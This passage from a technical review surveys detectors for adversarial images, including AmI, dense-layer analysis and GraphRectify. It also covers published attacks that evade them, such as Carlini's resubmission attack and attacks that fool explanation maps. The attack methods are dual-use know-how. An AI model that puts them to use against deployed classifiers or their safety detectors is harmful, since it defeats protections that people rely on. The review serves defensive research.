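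FeatureLens classified between 97.8 and 99.85 per cent of images correctly when tested on the same attack it was trained on. Its accuracy on attacks it had not seen ranged from 86.2 to 99.6 per cent. Yang and colleagues also tested it on images built to jailbreak models that accept both pictures and text. Accuracy was 86.8 per cent when each pixel could change by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, and 98.2 per cent with no limit. Half the images in each test set were adversarial, so an accuracy of 95 per cent could mean that the detector wrongly rejects up to one ordinary image in ten. No attacker in the main experiments knew about the detector.

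The paper supports its results with a theorem that some linear boundary in the space of 51 features separates an altered image from its original. The proof uses a different boundary for each pair of images. A linear boundary can separate any two distinct points, so the theorem does not show that a single boundary works for all images, which is what a detector needs.

These scores are about as high as those of the attribution detectors, and FeatureLens takes much less computation. It doesn't run the network at all, whereas ML-LOO runs it thousands of times for one small photograph. The same FeatureLens detector can also protect any classifier. Yang and colleagues compared it with two detectors that do use the model, including one based on the on-off patterns of its neurons, and FeatureLens did better, especially on unseen attacks. Neither of those two detectors uses attributions, so the comparison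 doesn't show whether attributions would have helped.

X-Ensemble offers better evidence on that point, because one of its five networks sees only the raw image and was trained the same way as the others. Against PGD and FGSM on CIFAR-10, this network had an AUC of at least 0.98, so the attribution maps could add almost nothing. The maps helped much more against untargeted ℓ2 attacks, which usually leave fainter traces in the pixels. For DeepFool, the AUC was 0.83 from the raw image and 0.99 from guided-backpropagation maps, and for Carlini–Wagner it was 0.86 and 0.99. These gaps may overstate the benefit of the maps, since hand-made image features might extract more from the raw image than that network did.

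Attributions might also be harder to imitate for a gray-box attacker who lacks the weights of f. Anyone who knows the design of FeatureLens can compute its 51 features for any image and adjust the image until those features look ordinary. An attribution map depends on f, so an attacker without the weights can only estimate it from a substitute model. None of the experiments above tested an attacker who knew the detector's design but lacked the weights of f. The closest is X-Ensemble's test on images built with a substitute model by attackers who knew neither the design nor the weights. On CIFAR-10, X-Ensemble detected ℓ2 attacks less well in this test than when attackers had the weights.

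## Detecting attacks from neurons and internal layers

ML-LOO improved once it used neurons from inner layers. Other detectors read those neurons directly, without computing attributions. The best-known example, AmI, finds neurons that respond to particular parts of a face and checks whether the network's output depends on them. Most of the others pass whole layers of activations to a second network without interpreting individual neurons. Both approaches did well at first against attackers who ignored the detector. But AmI failed against an attacker who kept trying, and a fully informed attacker beat one of the other detectors on 45 to almost 100 per cent of images.

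### How AmI finds neurons for eyes, nose and mouth

In an example from *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, by Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), a Carlini–Wagner attack makes VGG-Face, a widely used face-recognition network, identify a photograph of the actress Isla Fisher as the actor A.J. Buckley. Her eyes, nose and mouth look unchanged, so the researchers argue that the wrong answer must come from features people cannot perceive. Whether adversarial inputs work this way is disputed. Their detector, AmI, makes the network rely more on the recognisable features and checks whether the answer changes.

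Software first finds the outlines of facial features, and a person labels them as left eye, right eye, nose or mouth. AmI then looks for the neurons that respond to each feature, which Tao and colleagues call its witnesses. For the nose, this takes two experiments with a base photograph:

- **Substitution.** AmI pastes other people's noses onto the base face and records how much each neuron's activation changes. It keeps the neurons that change by more than the median for their layer.
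- **Preservation.** AmI pastes the base face's nose onto other faces. It keeps the neurons whose activation differs from its value on the base face by no more than the median.

A neuron counts as a witness for the nose only if its activation changes when the nose changes and stays fairly steady when everything except the nose changes. AmI repeats the procedure with ten photographs and takes a majority vote.

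Substitution alone would select too many neurons. A neuron that responds to skin tone anywhere in the picture will react to a new nose, but it will also react when the face around the original nose changes, so the preservation test removes it. Tao and colleagues swap noses instead of covering them with a black rectangle because a rectangle would find neurons that respond to the presence of any nose, which doesn't help tell people apart.

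Each test keeps about half of a layer, so if the two tests were unrelated, around a hundred neurons in a layer of 512 would pass both. AmI found fewer than 20 witnesses per feature in any layer. Most neurons that react strongly when the nose is replaced must therefore also react strongly to other changes in the face.

To check the witnesses, Tao and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell from these neurons' activations whether a picture contained a given feature. It was right for 93.5 to 99 per cent of pictures from the VGG-Face dataset, compared with 83 to 95.5 per cent for a classifier that used a whole late layer of 4,096 neurons. On a dataset of different people, the witness classifier was right for 84.5 to 97.5 per cent of pictures. The witnesses carry information about facial features, but this doesn't prove that VGG-Face uses them to identify people.

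### Strengthening the witnesses and weakening the rest

AmI makes a second model, f*, with the same weights as f, and rescales the activations as they pass through it. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the witness activations in a layer. If a neuron is not a witness and its activation v is above μ, AmI reduces it to

v′ = e^(−(v − μ)/(ασ)) · v, with α = 100.

If the neuron is a witness, AmI increases its activation to

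v′ = εv + (1 − e^(−(v − min)/(βσ))) · v, with ε = 1.15 and β = 60,

where min is the lowest witness activation.

In an invented example, a layer has μ = 2, σ = 1 and min = 0. A non-witness neuron's activation of 10 is multiplied by e^(−0.08), or 0.923, and falls 8 per cent to 9.23. For a witness neuron with activation 5, the first term is 1.15 × 5 = 5.75 and the second is (1 − e^(−5/60)) × 5, or about 0.40. The new activation is their sum, 6.15, an increase of 23 per cent.

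The gain depends heavily on β. With β = 8 the same witness would rise to 8.07, and with β = 5 it would rise to 8.91, a gain of 78 per cent. These changes also build up from layer to layer.

In pooling layers, AmI also trims the edges of the non-witness neurons' activation grids and stretches what remains back to the original size, for example from 28 × 28 down to 24 × 24 and up again. Tao and colleagues count this as part of weakening, but they did not test it separately from the exponential factor. Since that factor is so mild at α = 100, the trimming and stretching may account for much of weakening's effect.

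The detector runs both models on every input and rejects x if f(x) ≠ f*(x). It needs no adversarial examples for training.

### The original test

Tao and colleagues tested AmI against seven attacks on VGG-Face, with 100 adversarial images for each. Two add a visible object, either a patch or a pair of patterned glasses. Three are versions of Carlini–Wagner that limit the change in the ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The last two are FGSM and its multi-step version, BIM. All seven targeted VGG-Face alone, so the attacker knew f but was unaware of the detector.

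AmI caught 94 per cent of the adversarial images on average, with false-positive rates of 9.91 per cent on the main dataset and 8.97 per cent on 1,000 photographs from another dataset. It was compared with versions of AmI that had parts removed and with feature squeezing, an earlier detector that reduces an image's colour depth, smooths the image and checks whether the label changes.

| Version | False positives | Mean detection | Patches | FGSM and BIM |
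|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AmI | 9.9% | 94% | 97–98% | 90–91% |
| Witnesses from substitution only | 20.4% | 95% | 96–98% | 76–85% |
| Witnesses from preservation only | 30.6% | 90% | 89–96% | 87–89% |
| Weakening only | 7.9% | 89% | 94–97% | 86–87% |
| Strengthening only | 2.3% | 58% | 8–19% | 41–46% |
| No left-eye witnesses | 18.4% | 92% | 97–99% | 89–90% |
| No right-eye witnesses | 18.1% | 90% | 93–96% | 86–87% |
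| No nose witnesses | 27.4% | 93% | 97–99% | 90–94% |
| No mouth witnesses | 21.0% | 91% | 91–97% | 86–87% |
| Feature squeezing | 23.3% | 55% | 71–77% | 20–36% |

Using both experiments to choose witnesses hardly affects detection, but it cuts false positives by at least half. Tao and colleagues conclude that AmI is robust to losing the witnesses for one facial feature, because detection falls only slightly. However, the false-positive rate rises to about double or more.

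Weakening the non-witness neurons alone works almost as well as the full method, whereas strengthening the witnesses alone misses most patches. Much of AmI's success therefore seems to come from disturbing the non-witness neurons. Tao and colleagues did not try replacing the witnesses with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, which would have shown how much the meaning of the witnesses matters.

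Even the full version would wrongly reject about one in ten ordinary photographs. ExAD wrongly rejected about one in a hundred images, although these were much simpler.

### Carlini's reply

The abstract of *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) is the single word "No." Carlini points out that the AmI paper by Tao and colleagues has no threat model and makes no specific claim about robustness, so it is hard to say what would refute it. Tao and colleagues told him privately that they had meant attacks to change each pixel by at most 0.01 of the full range. Carlini notes that almost all earlier work allowed three times as much.

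His attack stayed within 0.01 and made no use of AmI's design:

1. Pick a wrong identity at random.
2. Build an image that f assigns to that identity with high confidence, using f alone.
3. Check whether f* gives the same wrong label.
4. If it does not, start again with another identity.

The attack eventually succeeded every time, after a median of 25 attempts. Carlini therefore reports a true-positive rate of 0 per cent, lower than AmI's false-positive rate.

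This attacker knows the weights of f and nothing about how the detector works, but he must find out whether it accepted each image. In practice he would need either a copy of the detector or a system that lets him keep submitting images. Most single attempts evidently failed, so the 0 per cent is the final result after a persistent attacker's repeated attempts, not the share of individual images that AmI misses. Tao and colleagues' 94 per cent is a rate per image, so both figures could be correct.

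The attack is also untargeted, meaning it succeeds if the system outputs any wrong identity. It would suit an attacker who wants to avoid recognition better than one who wants to impersonate a particular person. Carlini expected an attack designed against AmI to be much more efficient, but he did not build one.

### Attempts to reproduce both results

In *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) reran AmI with the published code and data. With the published setting, β = 60, AmI caught far fewer attacks than Tao and colleagues had reported. Ma and colleagues could match the reported figures exactly, but only by choosing a different β for almost every attack.

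| Attack | Reported by Tao and colleagues | Reproduced, β = 60 | β that matches the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, second target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, second target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

Ma and colleagues infer that the original accuracy came from tuning β. The exact matches are weak evidence for this, because with 100 images per attack the detection rate moves in steps of one percentage point, and someone who can adjust β freely can probably match any rate in the range. The failure to reproduce the results at β = 60 is more serious, since Tao and colleagues wrote that they had used this value, chosen with the help of 100 ordinary photographs. A defender could not tune β to each attack anyway without knowing which attack is coming.

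Ma and colleagues also generated 6,705 images with Carlini's code. At β = 60, four of them fooled both models in the same way, and AmI accepted all four, as Carlini had reported. At β = 5, it rejected all four. They conclude that AmI still works against his attack when β is set differently, and they criticise him for counting only the images that got through.

*Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) repeats the experiment and reports the full counts, which make β = 5 look much less attractive.

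| f's label | f*'s label | AmI | Images at β = 60 | Images at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Same | Accepts | 4,241 | 437 |
| Right | Different | Rejects | 10 | 4,948 |
| Wrong | Right | Rejects | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong | Same | Accepts | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong | Different and also wrong | Rejects | 6 | 1,320 |
| Total | | | 4,264 | 6,705 |

At β = 5, AmI rejected all 1,320 images that fooled f, but it also rejected 4,948 (92 per cent) of the 5,385 that f labelled correctly. At β = 60, it rejected only 10 of 4,251 correctly labelled images. The smaller β amplifies the witnesses so much that f* almost stops recognising faces, and it named the right person in only 437 of 6,705 images. AmI therefore reached a 100 per cent detection rate by rejecting nearly everything. The correctly labelled images were failed attacks, so the rejection rate for ordinary users' untouched photographs could be different,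 but Ma and Ye do not report it.

The two columns cannot describe the same images, because f's labels do not depend on β, and f mislabelled 13 images in one column and 1,320 in the other. Ma and Ye call the 4,264 images successful attacks, although f labelled all but 13 of them correctly. Carlini's attack nearly always needs to fool f before AmI matters, so Ma and Ye probably did not reproduce it at full strength.

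Ma and Ye also found that AmI's decisions varied with the operating system and the software framework. With Caffe on Linux, AmI missed all four listed images that fooled f. With PyTorch on a Mac, it caught two of four. With PyTorch on Windows, f correctly labelled two images that had fooled it on the other systems. They suggest that the Caffe and PyTorch versions of VGG-Face differ in accuracy. The sample is tiny, but if the software changes the results this much, it could also partly explain the failure to reproduce the original results.

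Tao and colleagues showed that neurons carrying information about facial features can be found, and that disagreement between two versions of a network can expose standard attacks. Their exact detection rates are in doubt. Carlini showed that AmI, as published, does not stop a patient attacker who can see its decisions. The re-examinations confirmed that AmI depends heavily on its settings, but found no usable setting that stops Carlini's attack. None of the four papers tested an attacker who targeted f and f* together. Both are ordinary networks with gradients, so an attacker who knew AmI's design and had the weights of f could build f* and attack both directly.

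### Dense-layer analysis

AmI requires a person to name the features that matter, which is easier for faces than for most other inputs. In dense-layer analysis, the detector learns useful patterns without this help. Sperl and colleagues took the idea for dense-layer analysis from research on testing neural networks, where engineers record which neurons a set of test inputs activates, much as software testers record which lines of code a test runs.

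The defender attacks his own network f and runs the adversarial images and their originals through it. For each image, he joins the activations of all the dense layers into one list. A second network learns to tell from this list whether the image is adversarial. In Sperl's main experiments, this detector had the same design for every classifier, with five hidden layers of 77 to 300 units each.

Sperl's main results are F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. A perfect detector scores 1. On MNIST, detectors trained and tested on the same attack scored 0.98 or 0.99. On CIFAR-10, they scored between 0.82 and 0.86 for four attacks and 0.73 for Carlini–Wagner. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary images and missed 2 per cent of attacks on MNIST, but wrongly flagged 14 per cent and missed 21 per cent on CIFAR-10.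 A detector that rejects one ordinary photograph in seven would be hard to use. Sperl did not tune the detector to each classifier, and he expects tuning would improve the results.

Sperl also trained each detector on one type of attack and tested it on six types together. Scores stayed between 0.92 and 0.97 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they ranged from 0.57 to 0.79, and the lowest score came from a detector trained on images built against another network. Defenders who want to catch unknown attacks should therefore train on images built against their own network.

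Two control experiments tested what the detector responds to. The first added random noise to ordinary images, distorting them as much as the adversarial ones, and included them in the test set. The score for FGSM fell from 0.99 to 0.90 on MNIST and from 0.82 to 0.79 on CIFAR-10, so the detector recognises more than noise. In the second, Sperl tried to train a detector to recognise ordinary images that f gets wrong, and failed. He takes this as evidence that attacks produce a pattern that ordinary mistakes do not. But a failed training run is weak evidence, especially because an accurate classifier makes few mistakes to train the detector on.

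The method also worked outside image classification. It scored 0.97 on film reviews with some words replaced and 0.86 on altered speech recordings.

In all these tests the attacker knew the weights of f and was unaware of the detector. Sperl then gave the attacker everything. He joined the classifier and detector into one network with an extra output for "alarm". If Z_max is the highest class score, assumed here to be positive, and Z_D is the detector's score, the extra output is

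(Z_D + 1) · Z_max.

The alarm's score exceeds Z_max exactly when Z_D is above zero, so the alarm has the highest score whenever the detector would reject the image. The attacker can then use the standard Carlini–Wagner attack to look for an image that gets a wrong class label instead of the alarm.

| Classifier | Attack success with the detector | Mean ℓ2 change, no detector | Mean ℓ2 change, with detector |
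|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, MNIST | 44.6% | 2.17 | 4.42 |
| Second small network, MNIST | 97.6% | 1.51 | 2.72 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 53.3% | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 0.13 | 0.38 |

Without the detector, the attack always succeeded. The detector made the attacker change the images two to three times as much, and Sperl argues that a person would notice the changes, so the attacks should not count as successful. His argument is plausible for the examples he shows, but not for the ResNet. The average change needed to beat the protected ResNet, 0.38, was smaller than the change that fooled the other CIFAR-10 classifier when it had no detector. He also chose the attack's settings to work against the unprotected classifiers and kept them for the protected ones. An attacker who adjusted them might succeed more than 44.6 or 53.3 per cent of the time.

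### Tracing distances through the layers

Dense-layer analysis uses the raw activations and ignores the order of the layers. In *Adversarial examples detection in features distance spaces*, Carrara, Becarelli and colleagues instead track how close an input is to each class from layer to layer. Carrara, Falchi and colleagues describe an earlier detector from the same group in ERCIM News, which used an input's nearest neighbours in only one layer.

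For each layer l and class c, they choose a reference point p_c from the activations of training images. If o is the activation of the input at that layer, the detector records its distance to every reference point:

e_l = (d(o, p_1), d(o, p_2), …, d(o, p_C)).

A recurrent network, a type designed for sequences, reads these lists in order and decides whether the input is adversarial.

In the invented example below, the network labels both images "shirt", but the second is a picture of a boot that an attacker has altered.

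| Distance to | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real shirt: typical shirt | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Real shirt: typical boot | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Altered boot: typical shirt | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Altered boot: typical boot | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

In layer 4, both images are close to the typical shirt, but in layers 1 and 2 the altered boot is still closer to the typical boot.

*Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (2022) found that adversarial images tend to approach the wrong class only in the later layers, while slowly moving away from the right class. The original images were already closer to the class the attack eventually reached than to other classes. An untargeted attack therefore tends to move an image only a short way, to a neighbouring class, which should leave a fainter trace.

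Carrara and colleagues tested their detector on a ResNet-50 classifier for ImageNet, against attackers unaware of the detector. They recorded distances to 1,000 classes after each of 16 blocks of layers. The AUC was between 0.996 and 0.997 for FGSM and three many-step attacks, and 0.854 for L-BFGS, a slower attack that looks for a small change. The first four attacks were allowed very large changes, from 20 to 80 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, so the detector's high scores on them are probably weak evidence that it would catch subtler ones. Measuring distances to each class's most central training image gave a mean AUC of 0.968, compared with 0.804 for distances to the average of the class's activations.

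In *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a network that recognises 500 people. Their best detector had a mean AUC of 0.960 for targeted attacks and 0.819 for untargeted ones. For the untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack, its AUC was only 0.599, not much better than guessing. They suggest that this attack stops at the nearest wrong identity, so the distances are hardly unusual.

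They also tried an attack that ignores the class label and moves the network's internal description of one face towards that of another. This is a more realistic threat, because many face-recognition systems compare such descriptions instead of using a classifier. With the smallest budget, the targeted version raised the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly matched from 4 to 93 per cent. Detectors trained only on the older attacks recognised the targeted images well, with a best AUC of 0.976 to 0.980, but the best AUC on the untargeted version was between 0.67 and 0.70.

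The good result for targeted attacks suggests that an image can resemble the chosen person at the end of the network and still look unusual in earlier layers. The experiment didn't test whether an attacker could imitate the person in those layers too, because its attacker knew the network but not the detector and had no reason to try. An attacker who knew that the detector measures distances at 16 points could add all 16 distances to the quantity that the attack minimises.

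*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) applies the same idea without a recurrent network. It compares an input's path through the layers with the path formed by each class's centres in those layers, then applies a threshold to the similarity. The method relies on activations clustering tightly around the class centres in the last few layers, where an adversarial input should match the wrong class better than the right one.

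### Moving a detector to another network

A detector that reads a network's activations is specific to that network. If a company replaces f with a newer model, the layers may have different sizes, and the same activation pattern may mean something else. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) developed a way to keep most of the old detector. Unusually, they also tested every version against a fully informed attacker.

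GraphRectify compresses the activations from each of four stages of the network into a list of 128 numbers, called a node. It links the four nodes according to how similar they are. A graph network then updates each node with information from the nodes linked to it and produces a score for the whole input. The defender trains this detector using the old classifier's activations on ordinary images and PGD attacks.

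To protect a new classifier, he freezes the graph network and trains only the parts that produce the nodes. Each new node v_new also gets a small correction, based on the node v_old that the old classifier produces for the same image:

v = v_new + 0.1 · tanh(R(v_new, v_old)).

R is a small trained network. The tanh function keeps its output between −1 and 1, so no number in the node can change by more than 0.1. The old classifier must keep running alongside the new one, which adds computation to every decision.

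Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three changes of classifier on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL-10 (another set of everyday objects). Without adaptation, the old detector had an average AUC of 0.299, worse than guessing. GraphRectify reached 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. Without either the correction or the old classifier's nodes, the AUC was 0.819.

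The advantage was largest on SVHN (0.938 against 0.819) and when the new classifier had a different type of architecture (0.850 against 0.781). With only 1 per cent of the training data, starting from scratch worked better (0.789 against 0.764).

The attacker in these tests had the new classifier, the detector and all their parameters. He could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, and looked for an image x′ that maximised

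ℓ(f(x′), y) − ℓ_d(x′),

where the first term is large when f is wrong and ℓ_d is small when the detector considers the image ordinary. The attacks did fool f, whose accuracy fell to 9 per cent. An AUC of 0.877 is far above the 0.625 to 0.641 that Wu and colleagues' gradient-direction detector managed against a similarly informed attacker, though that test used different images and a larger budget. With a fixed threshold, GraphRectify's decisions were right only 70.8 per cent of the time, so its ranking of images was much better than its actual decisions.

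The attacks may also have been too weak. Single-step FGSM was the hardest to detect, with an AUC of 0.836. PGD with 20 steps gave 0.874, and the longest attack, with 100 steps, gave 0.912. If the extra steps had helped the attacker avoid the detector, the AUC should have fallen. The first term can keep growing after f gives a wrong label, so the extra steps may mostly have made f more confident in that label. Vashagh and Razavi-Far gave both terms equal weight in every test. An attacker who put more weight on the detector once f was wrong might get a very different result.

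## When the explanation itself can be misled

A detector that uses explanations relies on the explanation g(x) looking wrong whenever the answer f(x) is wrong. But f and g are different functions of the same input, so a single change to x may give the attacker both the answer he wants and an explanation that looks harmless. Researchers have found such changes for almost every image they tried when the attacker knew which explanation method he had to mislead. The altered images were much less effective against methods he had not prepared for.

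### A model with two features

Suppose that a classifier sees only two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes a score for "shirt":

S = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂.

The classifier outputs "shirt" if S is above 2 and "boot" otherwise. The input gradient is (1 + x₂, 1 + x₁). The leave-one-out attribution, with 0 as the reference value, is (S − x₂, S − x₁). The table gives each attribution as percentage shares.

| Input | x₁, x₂ | S | Label | Gradient shares | Leave-one-out shares |
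|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2, 0.8 | 1.16 | boot | 60%, 40% | 27%, 73% |
| Attacker changes the label only | 0.7, 0.8 | 2.06 | shirt | 51%, 49% | 48%, 52% |
| Attacker also preserves the gradient shares | 0.5, 1.25 | 2.38 | shirt | 60%, 40% | 37.5%, 62.5% |

An attacker who only wants to change the label can raise x₁, but this changes both explanations. To keep the gradient shares at 60 and 40 per cent, he has to raise 1 + x₁ and 1 + x₂ by the same factor. This requires a slightly larger change to the input (an ℓ2 distance of 0.54 instead of 0.50) and still changes the leave-one-out shares. No other input has the same gradient shares and leave-one-out shares as the original, so an attacker can't change the label here while keeping both explanations exactly the same.

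An attacker can adjust 150,528 numbers in a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, and a detector has to accept a range of explanation maps because ordinary images differ from one another. The attacker may therefore be able to keep the maps from several explanation methods within the accepted range at once.

### Why a small change can alter the explanation

Explanations can also change while the label stays the same. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) reviews more than 50 papers on attacks of this kind and credits the first to Ghorbani and colleagues, who altered the gradient attributions of image classifiers. An attacker who can alter other people's inputs might use such changes to set off false alarms. Some attackers in the review tamper with the model itself. In one "fully disguising" attack, a hidden trigger in the input changes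 the label but leaves the original explanation in place. This requires much more power than an attacker who can only alter inputs would have.

Gradient maps are fragile because the slope of a network's score can change abruptly over a short distance. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, showed that, to a first approximation,

‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ δ · max|ξ|,

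where δ is the largest distance the attacker may move and the numbers ξ measure how sharply the score surface bends in different directions. In the two-feature model the largest |ξ| is 1, and the gradient moves exactly as far as the input does, by 0.54. A ReLU network's surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, so the gradient can swing round when the input crosses an edge.

One remedy trains the network with a penalty on the curvature of its scores. The other leaves the network unchanged and averages the gradient maps over many noisy copies of the image. If the noise has standard deviation σ and no score exceeds F in absolute value, the averaged maps of two inputs x and x′ differ by at most (2F/σ²)·‖x − x′‖. Both remedies made the maps steadier in experiments on photographs.

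A steadier map may help a detector, depending on what the detector checks. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a boot so that the network labels it "shirt". If the map for "shirt" looked abnormal on the original picture and barely changes under small alterations, it will still look abnormal after the attack. A detector that compares it with the maps of ordinary shirts could then reject the image. But a detector that relies on the map changing would miss the attack.

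### Misleading the classifier and the explanation together

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, tested whether an attacker could mislead a classifier and its explanation with the same image. Zhang and colleagues presented the study at the USENIX Security conference in 2020. They chose four explanation methods that work in different ways:

- Gradient saliency uses the size of the input gradient at each pixel.
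- CAM (class activation mapping) combines activations from the last convolutional layer, which still record roughly where in the image a pattern occurs.
- RTS uses a second network, trained to predict the map directly.
- MASK searches for a small region that lowers the class score when noise replaces it.

The classifiers were ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, each tested on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that it had labelled correctly. The attacker knew everything about the classifier and the explanation method, and tried to make the classifier assign a randomly chosen wrong label while keeping the explanation map similar to that of the original photograph.

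The classifier gave the chosen wrong label for every image in six of the eight combinations. In the other two, both involving MASK, it did so for 98 and 96 per cent of images. Zhang and colleagues compared two maps by dividing the area that both highlight by the area that either highlights. They considered an overlap above 0.5 plausible, and the average was higher than that in every combination. The average overlap was 0.65 for MASK, against 0.21 for a standard attack on the classifier alone, and 0.93 for RTS, against 0.29. On a prize-winning skin-lesion classifier, it was above 0.62 for all four methods. The success rates measure only wrong labels and the overlaps are averages, so the share of images that misled both the classifier and the explanation could be lower than 96 per cent.

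A person who expects the explanation to highlight the object in the picture would accept an unchanged map. A detector like ExAD might still flag it, because ExAD compares the map with ordinary maps for the wrongly predicted class. In one further experiment, the attacker aimed for a map that highlighted a random patch, and in another, for the map of an image from an unrelated class. The classifier was still wrong on 99 to 100 per cent of images. With CAM, the average distance was 0.04 to the chosen patch map and 0.50 to the original image's map. The evidence was much weaker with gradient saliency, where the distances were 0.10 and 0.16. The attacker can therefore often choose the map as well as the label, although Zhang and colleagues did not test the images on a detector trained on maps.

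They call the cause a "prediction-interpretation gap": each method describes only one aspect of what the network does, and an attacker has to make only that aspect look normal. Gradient saliency was the hardest to mislead, perhaps because the attack relies on the same gradients that the map displays. For integrated gradients they also proved a limit. If Δm is the attribution of the altered image x′, with the original x as the baseline, then

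f(x′) − f(x) ≤ Σᵢ |Δmᵢ|,

where f is the probability of the wrong class. The attributions add up to the left-hand side, and a sum can't exceed the sum of its absolute values. A confident error therefore requires some attribution to appear somewhere. But the limit is weak. Spread over 150,528 numbers, a rise in probability from 0 to 1 needs an average of only about 0.000007 each. Also, Δm is a stand-in for the difference between two ordinary maps, which normally use a plain baseline such as a black image.

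### Poor transfer between explanation methods

Zhang and colleagues then took images built to mislead one explanation method and computed their maps with the others. The table shows the average distance, for ResNet, between each altered image's map and the original image's map. A small distance means the explanation looked unchanged.

| Method that drew the map | Standard attack | Attack on gradient | Attack on CAM | Attack on MASK | Attack on RTS |
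|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| MASK | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

Each attack worked well on its own target, but an attacker who prepares for the wrong method gains little. On other methods, the distances were mostly close to those of a standard attack, which does not disguise the map. Images built to mislead MASK produced RTS maps more than three times as abnormal as the standard attack did. Some disguise carried over from CAM to RTS, where images built for CAM had distances about 40 per cent below the standard attack's.

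This favours a defender who keeps the choice of method secret. The defender could even pick a method at random for each input, since Kerckhoffs' principle allows that choice to be secret. If there are four equally likely methods and an attack on one doesn't mislead the others, an image that always misleads one method would pass about one time in four. That stops most single attempts, but not an attacker who can keep resubmitting the image.

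A defender who runs all the explanation methods, as ExAD does with its five, doesn't need to hide which one is in use. The attacker then has to find one image that gets past every method at once. Zhang and colleagues proposed this defence but noted that the methods often disagree about ordinary images, which makes it unclear how to combine them, and that an attacker who knows the list can design an attack against all of them.

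Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, tested both ideas with a VGG16 classifier and 100 ImageNet photographs. Their attacker knew the classifier's weights and tried to make one image's heatmap resemble another's without changing the label. Attacks aimed at guided backpropagation were much less effective when the defender used LRP instead.

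Rieger and Hansen then averaged the maps from three methods and told the attacker which ones. The attack raised the correlation with the chosen map by 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods and by 0.54 for the average. In another test, the attacker tried to remove all attribution from a central square of the map. The average kept 14 per cent of the original attribution there, compared with 1 to 6 per cent for single methods. They conclude that the averaged explanation stays robust even when the attacker knows everything, but "less fragile" is a better description, because the average still lost 86 per cent of its attribution in the attacked square.

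The attack on the average may also have been too weak. It changed the images by less than half as much as any attack on a single method, which may mean that the attacker could have changed them more, though Rieger and Hansen take it as a sign of robustness. Their theoretical argument doesn't settle whether the average is robust. They show that the average map's error is smaller than the typical error of the individual maps, and that the difference equals the disagreement among them. If an attacker moves all the maps in the same direction and leaves no disagreement among them, averaging doesn't reduce the error.

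Other results suggest that an attack on one explanation method can also mislead others. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues found that changes aimed at plain gradient maps also disturbed integrated gradients, especially in networks with less smooth score surfaces. Both methods rely on the same gradients, so a defender gains less from using them together than from combining a gradient method with one such as MASK. The pair that Rieger and Hansen used, LRP and guided backpropagation, is not reliably independent either. In the tests of ExAD, images built to mislead LRP usually got past the guided-backpropagation detectors too. Rieger and Hansen attacked guided backpropagation instead and measured correlation rather than detection, so both results may be right.

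*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022) found that altered passages disturbed explanations from other methods and models, though less than direct attacks did. Some of the changes worked without access to the target model or its explanation method.

These last two experiments measure whether an explanation changed, not whether it came to look normal. If an attack on one explanation method also changes the explanations from other methods, a detector has more signs of the attack. To evade detection, the attacker needs the other explanations to look normal too, and there is much less evidence that this happens.

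Hiding the classifier from an attacker seems to protect less than hiding the explanation method. *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023) reports success rates of 95 to 100 per cent against classifiers and their explanations without access to the model's internals. Adversarial images made for one classifier also fooled others 69 per cent of the time on average, with a map overlap of 0.90. These figures don't measure transfer between explanation methods.

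### What a human reviewer can notice

Some systems show the explanation to a human reviewer instead of a detector. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, set out what the reviewer could notice. Their framework covers how the model's label f(x), the reviewer's own label h(x) and the true class y compare, and whether the model's explanation fits any of them.

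A reviewer who sees only the input has no reason to object to an ordinary adversarial image, because the change is invisible. If he also sees the model's label, the attack may fail because he notices the mismatch, as when a boot is labeled "shirt". The attack can still succeed if he has no time to intervene, as in a self-driving car, or if he is already mistaken. Vadillo and colleagues describe an attack in which a doctor has misread a scan that the model classifies correctly, and the attacker alters the scan so that the model's output matches the doctor's misreading.

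Explanations add further possibilities, shown here for a picture of a boot.

| Model's label | Explanation | What the reviewer can notice |
|---|---|---|
| "Boot" | Highlights something irrelevant | The reasons look wrong although the label is right |
| "Shirt" | Supports "shirt" | The label doesn't fit the picture, but the explanation backs it up |
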